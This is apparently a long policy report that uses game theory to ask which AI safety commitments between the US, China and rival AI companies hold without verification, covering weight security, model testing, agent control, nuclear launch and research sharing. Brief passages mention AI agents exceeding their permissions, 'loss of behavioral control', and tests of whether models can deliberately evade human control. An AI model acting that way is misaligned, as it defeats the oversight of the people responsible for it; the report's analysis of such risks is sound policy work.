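# Which AI safety commitments hold between rivals without verification

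## What makes a commitment between rivals self-enforcing?

AI safety commitments are promises by states and companies to build advanced AI within stated limits. Some cover how a developer manages its existing systems, such as how it tests them and who can access them. Others cover how fast it builds the next system, or whether it builds it at all. The parties are usually competitors. The United States and China each want the military and economic advantages of the strongest AI, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell rival products. Each party therefore has to consider whether the others will keep their commitments when nobody can force them to.

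A commitment between rivals is self-enforcing when a company would not gain by secretly breaking it. One example is a promise to guard model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, against theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a company that neglects security saves a little money but risks handing its most valuable asset to a thief, who may work for a rival. A promise to stop training stronger models also costs money to keep and is also hard for outsiders to check, but it invites cheating because a company that secretly keeps training while its rivals have stopped gets ahead of them.

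Anthropic's recent conduct shows the difference between a company securing its own model weights, which requires nothing from rivals, and a lasting pause. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were mainly to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic asked no rival for a matching delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a lasting pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Proposals for such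 a pause tend to come with conditions for the same reason. Fudan University's analysis of a pause that Anthropic had proposed describes leading laboratories in several countries suspending work together, subject to effective verification.

### Commitment, equilibrium and verification

A commitment is a promise to follow a stated course of action. Making one does not by itself change what a party will want when the time comes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the incentive to break an agreement among the basic obstacles to cooperation, whether between people, organisations or states.

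The economist Thomas Schelling studied commitments that change incentives. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind the troops cannot retreat, and the enemy knows it. According to *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for the economics Nobel they shared that year, such tactics work if the commitment is irreversible or very costly to undo. Most AI safety promises are easy to reverse. A company that stops training keeps its chips, staff and data, and can start again whenever it likes.

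A self-enforcing commitment is one that each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest, with no outside enforcer. Under the rule in Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party abandons an agreement if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. (Present value counts later gains for less than immediate ones.) In a book chapter also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (2009) added that the decision depends on whether each party believes it is better off. A commitment can therefore collapse because one side has misjudged its interests, even if both would have done better to continue.

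In game theory, a self-enforcing commitment corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If joint restraint is an equilibrium, neither rival has a reason to break it as long as it expects the other to keep it. But Robert Aumann doubted that agreeing on an equilibrium is enough to bring it about.

Monitoring is gathering information about what a rival is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the rival is keeping a specific commitment. Monitoring by satellite can reveal a new data centre, but the photographs may be nearly useless for verifying a promise to train no model above a certain size, because they show the building and not the work inside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead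 other countries in capping the size of training runs and barring dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other.

### Three games and their equilibria

Each of the games below has two players with two choices. Restraint means keeping the safety measure. Racing means dropping it to gain speed or power. Four letters stand for one side's payoffs:

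- C, when both sides show restraint
- T, when it alone races
- R, when both race
- S, when it alone shows restraint

The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), so 4 doesn't mean twice as good as 2. The first number in each cell is for the side choosing the row, and the second is for its rival. The letters used here may have different meanings in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, like many textbooks, uses R for the reward of joint cooperation.

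**A unilateral measure** pays whatever the rival does (C > T and S > R).

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Racing | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a side gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. If its rival races, the side gets 2 from restraint and 1 from racing. Restraint is therefore better whatever the rival does, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the rival, so joint restraint is the only equilibrium. Each side still prefers its rival to show restraint, because it then gets 4 instead of 2, but racing in reply would only lower its own payoff. Guarding model weights plausibly works this way, since a rival's carelessness with its weights is no reason to be careless with one's own.

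In an assurance game, each side does best by showing restraint if its rival does too, and by racing if its rival races (C > T and R > S).

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Racing | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a side gets a payoff of 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so restraint is better. If its rival races, the side gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so racing is better. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, because neither side gains by switching alone. The outcomes where only one side races are unstable, because either side would gain 1 by switching to match the other.

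This game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Schelling's version, two generals both prefer peace, and each prepares for war only if he suspects that the other is doing so. Schelling thought that rational players with no doubts about each other's payoffs would probably keep the peace, but that a little nervousness could spread until peace collapsed. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

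In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Each side's payoffs rank T > C > R > S, where T is the payoff for racing alone, C for joint restraint, R for a joint race, and S for restraint alone.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Racing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival shows restraint, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, when both could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia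 of Philosophy points out, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Trust therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a side that feels certain of its rival's restraint can race and get 4, the highest payoff.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, includes an example with higher stakes. A defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on weapons that kill without human confirmation. The best outcome for the minister's country is to press ahead while the rival keeps to the limits (T), followed by limits on both sides (C), then an arms race (R), and last, keeping to the limits while the rival quietly presses ahead (S), so T > C > R > S.

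People can model the same measure as different games. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 multi-actor AI risks to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. They asked for generous matching, so the figure doesn't estimate anyone's real payoffs. But it suggests that a description of a risk is seldom enough to determine which game the parties are in. People still disagree about which game a joint slowdown of AI development would be.

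Two rivals may also have different payoffs, and one side's temptation to race is enough to undo the commitment for both. Suppose one side faces a prisoner's dilemma while the other has the payoffs of an assurance game. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer restraint if the first also held back, but if it knows the first side's payoffs, it expects the first to race and so races too.

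In the game of chicken, racing alone is the best outcome and a joint race is the worst (T > C > S > R). Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in catastrophe for everybody might rank the outcomes this way. That fear does not make joint restraint stable, because either side would still gain by being the only one to race. In the equilibria where each side makes a definite choice, one side races and the other holds back.

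### Two tests for a safety measure

For any proposed measure, it helps to ask first whether a party gains by breaking the commitment while its rival keeps it. It does if T, the payoff from doing so, is larger than C, the payoff when both keep the commitment. This is the case in a prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, but not in an assurance game or a unilateral measure, where C is larger.

The other test is whether the rival could see the breach. That depends on satellites, inspectors, leaks and the physical traces an activity leaves, not on the order of the payoffs, so a measure can pass either test and fail the other. Breaking a promise not to sell a certain model is profitable but easy to see, because selling is public. Lax security around model weights is very hard for a rival to see but mostly hurts the company that permits it. Secret training during a pause may be both profitable and hidden,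 which is the worst combination.

A measure nobody can check may therefore still hold if nobody gains by breaking it. How firmly it holds depends on the game. A unilateral measure requires no information about the rival. An assurance game requires confidence in the rival, because neither side wants to cheat but each may race if it cannot see that the other is holding back. A clear view of the rival is enough to solve this problem. If one side visibly holds back first, the other gets a payoff of 4 for following and 3 for racing, so it follows.

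The same ability to see the rival's move does not produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play only once. If the first side holds back, the second side sees this and races, because racing gives it a payoff of 4 and restraint would give it 3. The first side foresees this and races from the start. David Hume described two farmers in this position, who each need the other's help with the harvest on a different day. Neither helps, and both lose their crops.

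In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, detecting a breach matters because the injured side can then respond. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and each side shows restraint until it sees the other race, then races in every later year. A cheat caught within the year gets 4 instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 every year after. By Telser's rule, the breach is not worthwhile unless the cheat values each year at less than half of the year before. If the breach stays hidden for five years, the cheat gains one extra unit in each of those years before its losses begin, and if nobody ever discovers it, there are no losses.

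Repeated play does not always sustain cooperation. According to *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory*, the conditions that make cooperation harder to sustain include a large number of players, delay in seeing what others do, a short horizon and a high chance that the relationship will end for outside reasons. A known final round is especially damaging in theory. Each side gains by cheating in that round because no later one remains in which to punish it. Both sides foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people often cooperate until near the end anyway. Still, a government or company that expects somebody to win the AI race for good within a few years has reason to think it is close to the last round, and the threat of later retaliation will weigh less with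 it.

Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into a series of small steps, so that each side risks little at each step and always has something to lose by cheating. This helps only if each side can tell whether the other has taken its step.

### States and companies as rivals

States and companies face the same games but have different means of enforcement. No court can compel the United States or China to keep an agreement. They can retaliate, impose sanctions or withdraw, and each must decide for itself when to do so. Their agreements on AI have so far required little of them. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to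 ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). None of these commitments requires either side to give up a capability it wants.

Governments can bind companies, though they often choose not to. A few days after Xi's visit, the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards, but creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In that form, the accord needs to be self-enforcing as much as any promise between states does. That may change, since the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open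 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

Binding law can change the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma again stand for amounts, and a court fines companies 2 units for racing. T drops from 4 to 2 and R from 2 to 0, while C stays at 3 and S at 1. Restraint now gives a company more than racing does, whether its rival holds back (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0), so the prisoner's dilemma has become a unilateral measure. The fine works only on breaches that a regulator can discover, which is one argument for starting with laws that make companies disclose what they do. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as two such laws that Amodei favours as a first step, but objects that such gradual lawmaking is too slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away.

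A domestic fine also does little about a competitor abroad. A US law can make a commitment between OpenAI and Anthropic hold by binding both to the same limit, but it cannot reach a Chinese laboratory working in China. A government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma with another state has a motive to spare its own companies the fine, because the fine would slow only its own side.

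## Which safety measures would each side take whatever its rival did?

A government that refuses to slow its own companies because it fears a foreign rival may still want them to take precautions. If criminals use an American model to shut down American hospitals, the damage is the same whether or not Chinese companies were careful. A unilateral measure is a precaution that leaves a government better off whatever its rival does (C > T and S > R). The rival can rely on such a measure without verifying it, provided the rival has judged that government's interests correctly.

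### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a strategy called "AI safety in parallel", built on measures that each government would take whatever its rival did. Sheehan, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each government to develop AI and reduce its risks because its own national security requires both. Agreements that bind both sides "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, so they would be a bonus that the strategy doesn't depend on.

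There are other reasons for putting agreements second. Officials and companies inside each country make the most important decisions, and they follow their own interests. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so Sheehan thinks it is more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely than for them to do the same things. And a government that works on safety only as a concession to another will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials offered more safety in return for looser US export controls on chips, Sheehan would have the Americans refuse. In this report's terms, such a trade would turn a measure that China might take for its own benefit into one that lasts only as long as China keeps getting the chips.

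The two governments would still talk. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. American officials can't simply trust that their Chinese counterparts are testing for a particular danger, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. The two sides could also use the talks to exchange some safety research. Sheehan's strategy is mostly "coordination", in which parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish this from "collaboration", in which the parties work together.

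The two governments have so far kept roughly to this pattern. In September 2026 they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and planned a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But neither agreed to slow anything down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the American think tank SCSP. How much safety the strategy provides therefore depends on how many measures are in each side's own interest.

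### Securing model weights

Guarding model weights protects a developer's most valuable asset but slows its work somewhat. Under strict security, fewer researchers can access the model, and those who can must work on isolated machines and wait for approvals.

A company may decide that protecting its model's weights from theft takes too long if the model will be obsolete in a few months, or if it must release something soon to raise money. A company that lets anyone download its weights has nothing left to steal. The company's government may see things differently, because a theft that loses the company some revenue could also end the country's lead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. California's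 SB 53 requires developers to report thefts of model weights, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

### Testing one's own models

A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, learns what the model can do before releasing it. The developer's government also learns from the tests which government systems need repair before somebody else has a similar model.

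The US government came to this view despite its dislike of regulation. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety and replaced it with one about American dominance (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). The June 2026 order also rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out any mandatory licence, but it directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models need special handling. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating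 advanced models before deployment.

Developers in China must register their models and submit them for testing, according to Sheehan. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia have a framework that requires testing for extreme risks before release. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has set out a special tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ computing operations, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar threshold.

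In a close race, a 30-day wait for testing can use up much of a developer's lead. A developer will be tempted to cut testing short when a few weeks could decide who is first, or when it expects a bad result. It gives up less by running the tests than by holding back a finished model, so it might keep a promise to test its models and still break a promise to act on what it finds.

### Keeping AI agents under control

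An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often using other software. When an agent leaks data or does something it wasn't permitted to do, its operator is usually the first to be harmed.

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a framework for AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the country's first systematic treatment of the subject. Developers must sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those that the agent may make alone, the news site Forkast reports. In its own explanation, the regulator lists "loss of behavioral control" among the risks. The framework also sets a target of 70 percent adoption of agents across China's major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive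 AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk sectors such as healthcare face mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Beijing seems to regard control as a condition for using agents widely, and that motive doesn't depend on American restraint.

In July Chinese standard setters published draft security requirements for how AI agents interact with one another and with outside tools, and they are preparing a mandatory national standard, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). China's highest court considers a provider of AI software liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. But Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, notes an official commentary under which developers owe a higher standard of care for more autonomous systems.

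AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a Chinese working group's 90-page report on agents. The report concentrates on near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and gives less space to the loss of human control. Self-interest would produce roughly this emphasis, because the near-term problems mainly harm the people who build and use the agents.

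Supervision slows an agent down because the agent has to stop and ask for approval. In a bank or a hospital, the delay is probably worth it. The decision is harder for an AI company whose agents help build its next model, because the delay also holds up whatever that model would be used for. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that companies are close to having AI train a more powerful successor by itself. A company that thinks its rival is about to reach that point has a strong reason to stop making its agents wait. In November 2026, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which suggests that they don't expect self-interest to be enough.

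### Blocking criminals and terrorists

Both governments have an interest in keeping advanced models away from people who would use them to attack their citizens. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. In May, according to GCSP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

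A company that screens its users pays for the computing power to do so and turns away some honest customers by mistake. Most victims of misuse have no connection to the company, so unless the law makes it liable, it gains mainly in reputation. A government has more at stake only when the victims are its own people. Bessent complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If those attacks mostly hit foreigners, Beijing has less reason to pay for stopping them.

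The benefit of blocking misuse also depends on the rival, so of the measures so far, this is the one a side is least certain to take alone. A terrorist whom every American company turns away can try a Chinese model. If that model is just as capable and has no safeguards, the American companies have paid for theirs and achieved little. Restraint alone may then be worth less than racing (S < R), which would make this an assurance game rather than a unilateral measure. A joint protocol therefore makes more sense for blocking misuse than for guarding weights.

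### How far domestic rules prove self-interest

Domestic rules are fairly good evidence that a government wants a measure for its own sake. Neither Trump's June order nor Beijing's agent framework was a concession. The order contains no clause that depends on what China does, and Beijing issued its framework a week before the summit that led to the AI dialogue.

The rules do not show how much each side will give up for safety. China's early AI regulations were meant to protect the state's control over online information, as Sheehan notes, and regulators applied the same tools to other risks only later. The American order is mostly about cybersecurity, which the government needs to protect its own computers. The strictest American rules come from the states. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, but a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override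 some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. A mistaken launch by a machine could lead to the destruction of the country that built it, and no leader wants to give up that much power. But human control delays a launch by minutes, so a government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could order a reply might prefer an automatic response.

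In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the commitment in one sentence, without defining any terms or providing for checks. Later accounts sometimes broaden it. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, describe an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the readout refers only to the decision to use the weapons.

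The statement required nothing new of the United States, which had made the same pledge with Britain and France in 2022. China's position did change, at least in public. It had declined to sign an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023, and Camp and Bachman suggest that it may have been reluctant to limit its options. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and said "you need to start somewhere". Asked whether Trump would keep to the agreement, Sullivan said there had been no assurances.

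The statement probably changed nobody's plans for launching nuclear weapons, but it put China's view on record and gave later negotiators something to build on. It is a good example of a promise that holds because neither side wants to break it, though one could object for the same reason that such easy promises are shallow. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI launching nuclear weapons, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

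Rivals agree less about the systems around the launch decision than about the decision itself. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, the United Nations reported. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. The three Western countries had already pledged human control over launch, so their votes probably don't mean that they wanted to give it up. They may have wanted to remain free to use AI in warning and analysis, where speed is useful. Those uses are also dangerous, because false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch, according to experts cited in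 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Human control over launch doesn't remove this danger, since a president could rely on such data when giving the order.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

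Bessent's remark is plausible for nuclear launch but doubtful for conventional war. A drone swarm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so an army could gain by dropping the approval rule while its enemy keeps it (T > C). The defence minister in Cobben and colleagues' example faced that temptation. How far the remark holds depends largely on what counts as a "major" operation.

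### Why each side does too little

Even when a measure is in a side's own interest, it will usually do less of it than would be best for both. Suppose that when a side spends s on safety, it gets a benefit of a√s and its rival gets a benefit of b√s. The square root represents diminishing returns, since a side has to spend four times as much to double the benefit. The rival benefits because some accidents, such as an engineered epidemic, would cross borders.

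Each side increases its safety spending, s, until the last unit spent brings it one unit of benefit. This happens when a/(2√s) = 1, so each side spends a²/4. This amount doesn't depend on the rival's spending, so neither side needs to trust or observe the other. But each side ignores the benefit to its rival. If they counted both benefits, they would replace a with a + b and each spend (a + b)²/4. Each side therefore spends only a fraction (a/(a + b))² of this joint optimum.

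| Benefit to the rival | Actual effort as a share of the joint optimum |
|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 100% |
| A third of one's own (b = a/3) | 56% |
| Equal to one's own (b = a) | 25% |
| Three times one's own (b = 3a) | 6% |

If a = b = 4, then without an agreement each side puts in 4 units of effort and gets a net payoff of 12. If both put in 16, each would get 16. But a side that went back to 4 while its rival stayed at 16 would get 20, and the rival would get 8. If we count 16 units as restraint and 4 as racing, the payoffs are T = 20, C = 16, R = 12 and S = 8, which is a prisoner's dilemma. So for the same safety measure, each side makes the first 4 units of effort in its own interest, but the other 12 need an enforceable agreement.

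The figure of a quarter depends on the square root. If the benefit grows as sᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, the share becomes (a/(a + b)) raised to the power 1/(1 − k). When the two benefits are equal, each side does less than half of what would be best for both. The share approaches a half if returns diminish very quickly and zero if they hardly diminish.

The shortfall should be largest where most of the harm would fall on others, as when criminals use one country's models to attack another. Guarding weights can be an exception. If the likely thief is the rival, better security hurts the rival, so b is negative and each side spends more than the joint optimum. But b is positive again if the thief is a criminal gang that might attack either country.

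### Does racing undo these measures?

So far the calculation has counted only what a side spends on effort. In a race, effort also takes time, which becomes more valuable as the rival gets closer. Camp and Bachman report the common worry that governments and companies in an AI arms race will cut corners on safety. If time pressure raises the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to c, a side puts in a²/(4c²) units, so doubling the cost cuts effort to a quarter. With a and b equal, a side that was doing a quarter of what would have been best for both at the old cost now does a sixteenth of that amount.

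For a measure that a developer either takes or doesn't, such as a 30-day test, the effect is more abrupt. Once the developer loses more from the delay than it gains from the test, it does worse by holding back alone than by racing (S < R), so it no longer has reason to run the test unilaterally. Because the loss from delay, c, depends on how fast the rival is moving, safety in parallel depends on the rival more than the name suggests.

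But racing also raises a, because more powerful models are more dangerous to the country that builds them. In the formula, effort depends on the ratio of a to c, so it shrinks only if the cost of delay grows faster than the danger. Some signs suggest that the danger is catching up. The Trump administration began testing models for hacking ability while promising to stay ahead of China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that as the race accelerates, China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is another sign.

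Some safety measures may also slow development very little. According to Sheehan, China built the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improve performance. A company in a hurry would use such a technique anyway.

The Chinese example is encouraging but covers mostly easy measures, such as registering models and controlling what they publish. It is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety meant halting its own research agents for a month while a rival's kept working. For that kind of measure, I think the objection is stronger than the reply.

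A law requiring every American developer to give the government 30 days with a new model would make the delay less harmful to each developer, because none would fall behind another. The June order is voluntary, so a company that takes part may lose up to a month to an American competitor that doesn't.

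## Does it pay to share warnings and safety research with a rival?

American officials who test a new model for hacking ability protect American computers whether or not China does the same. But telling Chinese officials how the test works helps Americans only if the Chinese use the test to prevent an accident that would have reached the United States, and they might use it to build a better hacking model instead. Sharing the test also can't be undone, whereas a government can stop testing at any time.

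Sharing warnings and safety research with a rival is worthwhile if the harm it prevents the rival from causing outweighs what the sharer loses by making the rival more capable and by revealing sensitive information, such as a gap in its own defences. When that is true, sharing makes sense even if the rival shares nothing in return, just as it makes sense to guard one's own model weights whatever the rival does.

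### When a safer rival is worth a stronger one

Sheehan gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The two percentages measure different things, so it isn't enough that 25 is more than 2. Suppose accidents with Chinese AI cost the United States D a year on average, and the technique would prevent a quarter of that damage. Suppose also that each extra 1 percent of Chinese capability costs the United States K a year, and that the disclosure itself reveals something worth E. Sharing then pays if

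0.25D > 2K + E

If the disclosure reveals nothing (E = 0), D must be more than 8 times K. With K at 10, the Americans should share if they expect Chinese accidents to cost them more than 80 a year. If E is also 10, the threshold rises to 120.

Two people can agree about what the technique does and still disagree about sharing it. Someone who mainly fears an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes control will put D high, while someone who mainly fears losing the race will put K high. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). That month US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. China called the accusation groundless, but an official who believes it will expect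 Chinese companies to extract as much capability as they can from anything Americans share. A close race raises K further, because if China is 1 percent behind, a gain of 2 percent puts it ahead.

The rival may respond to having a safer model by releasing it sooner or spending less on supervision, which would reduce the benefit of sharing. If this offsets half of the safety gain, the technique prevents only an eighth of the damage, and D must exceed 16K even when E is zero.

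Better tools can also lead a rival to put more effort into safety. In the earlier square-root model, with a = b = 4, a rival that puts 4 units of effort into safety gives the other side a benefit of 8. If a new technique makes any given effort 25 percent more effective, the rival's best choice rises to 6.25 units, and the other side's benefit rises to 12.5. A government that wants safety for its own sake might increase its effort in this way, but a company that only wants to pass a regulator's test at the lowest cost probably would not.

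The rival might also have found the technique without help. Sheehan describes Chinese researchers as very inventive, even with far less computing power than the Americans. Suppose D is 200, and K and E are both 10. The technique prevents damage of 50 but adds capability that sets the sharer back by 20, so the sharer gains 30 before subtracting E for what the disclosure reveals. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival would soon have found the technique anyway, sharing accounts for only a fifth of that gain on average, or 6. This is less than E, so the Americans should not share the technique.

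### Locks for nuclear weapons

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. They say the Americans could share the designs because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons themselves.

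The locks fit the condition for sharing almost perfectly. They could prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch, which might have killed millions of Americans. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although it might make a government more willing to give bombs to its troops.

The evidence for the story is weaker than its popularity suggests. Bucknall and colleagues take it from a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. National Security Action Memorandum 160 records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to fit such locks to nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The date matches, but the decision concerned Western weapons, so it doesn't confirm that the Americans gave designs to Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues also don't report whether the Soviets used the designs. The episode is better evidence that a state may want to help its rival during an arms race than that the help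 made anyone safer.

AI developers would often find it harder to separate the lock from the bomb, because some safety techniques also make a model more useful.

### Which research costs least to share

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival catch up with the leader.
- It may expose other secrets. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for instance, could require each side to describe the weak points of its own infrastructure.
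- A hostile partner may use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

The first two risks belong to K in the formula, and the third belongs to E. Sabotage is another risk, but it doesn't arise when one side only explains an idea to the other.

They then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a site's hardware and security |
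| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse the cluster or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The rival may learn how to make its own models stronger |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and shared protocols less challenging than the other two areas. A verification method usually confirms an existing claim, so it seldom improves a model. Developing it together also gives both sides more reason to trust the result. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. One side could still plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest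 developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Evaluations are riskier to share, because finding the limits of a model's abilities requires techniques for drawing out its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the idea into some of their reasoning models. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability measure their progress.

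This comparison covers only the risks of sharing, since Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research. That is a serious gap for protocols, because a rival may become no safer by signing one that contains only what it already knows. Evaluations are riskier to share than protocols but may do more good. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange is ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

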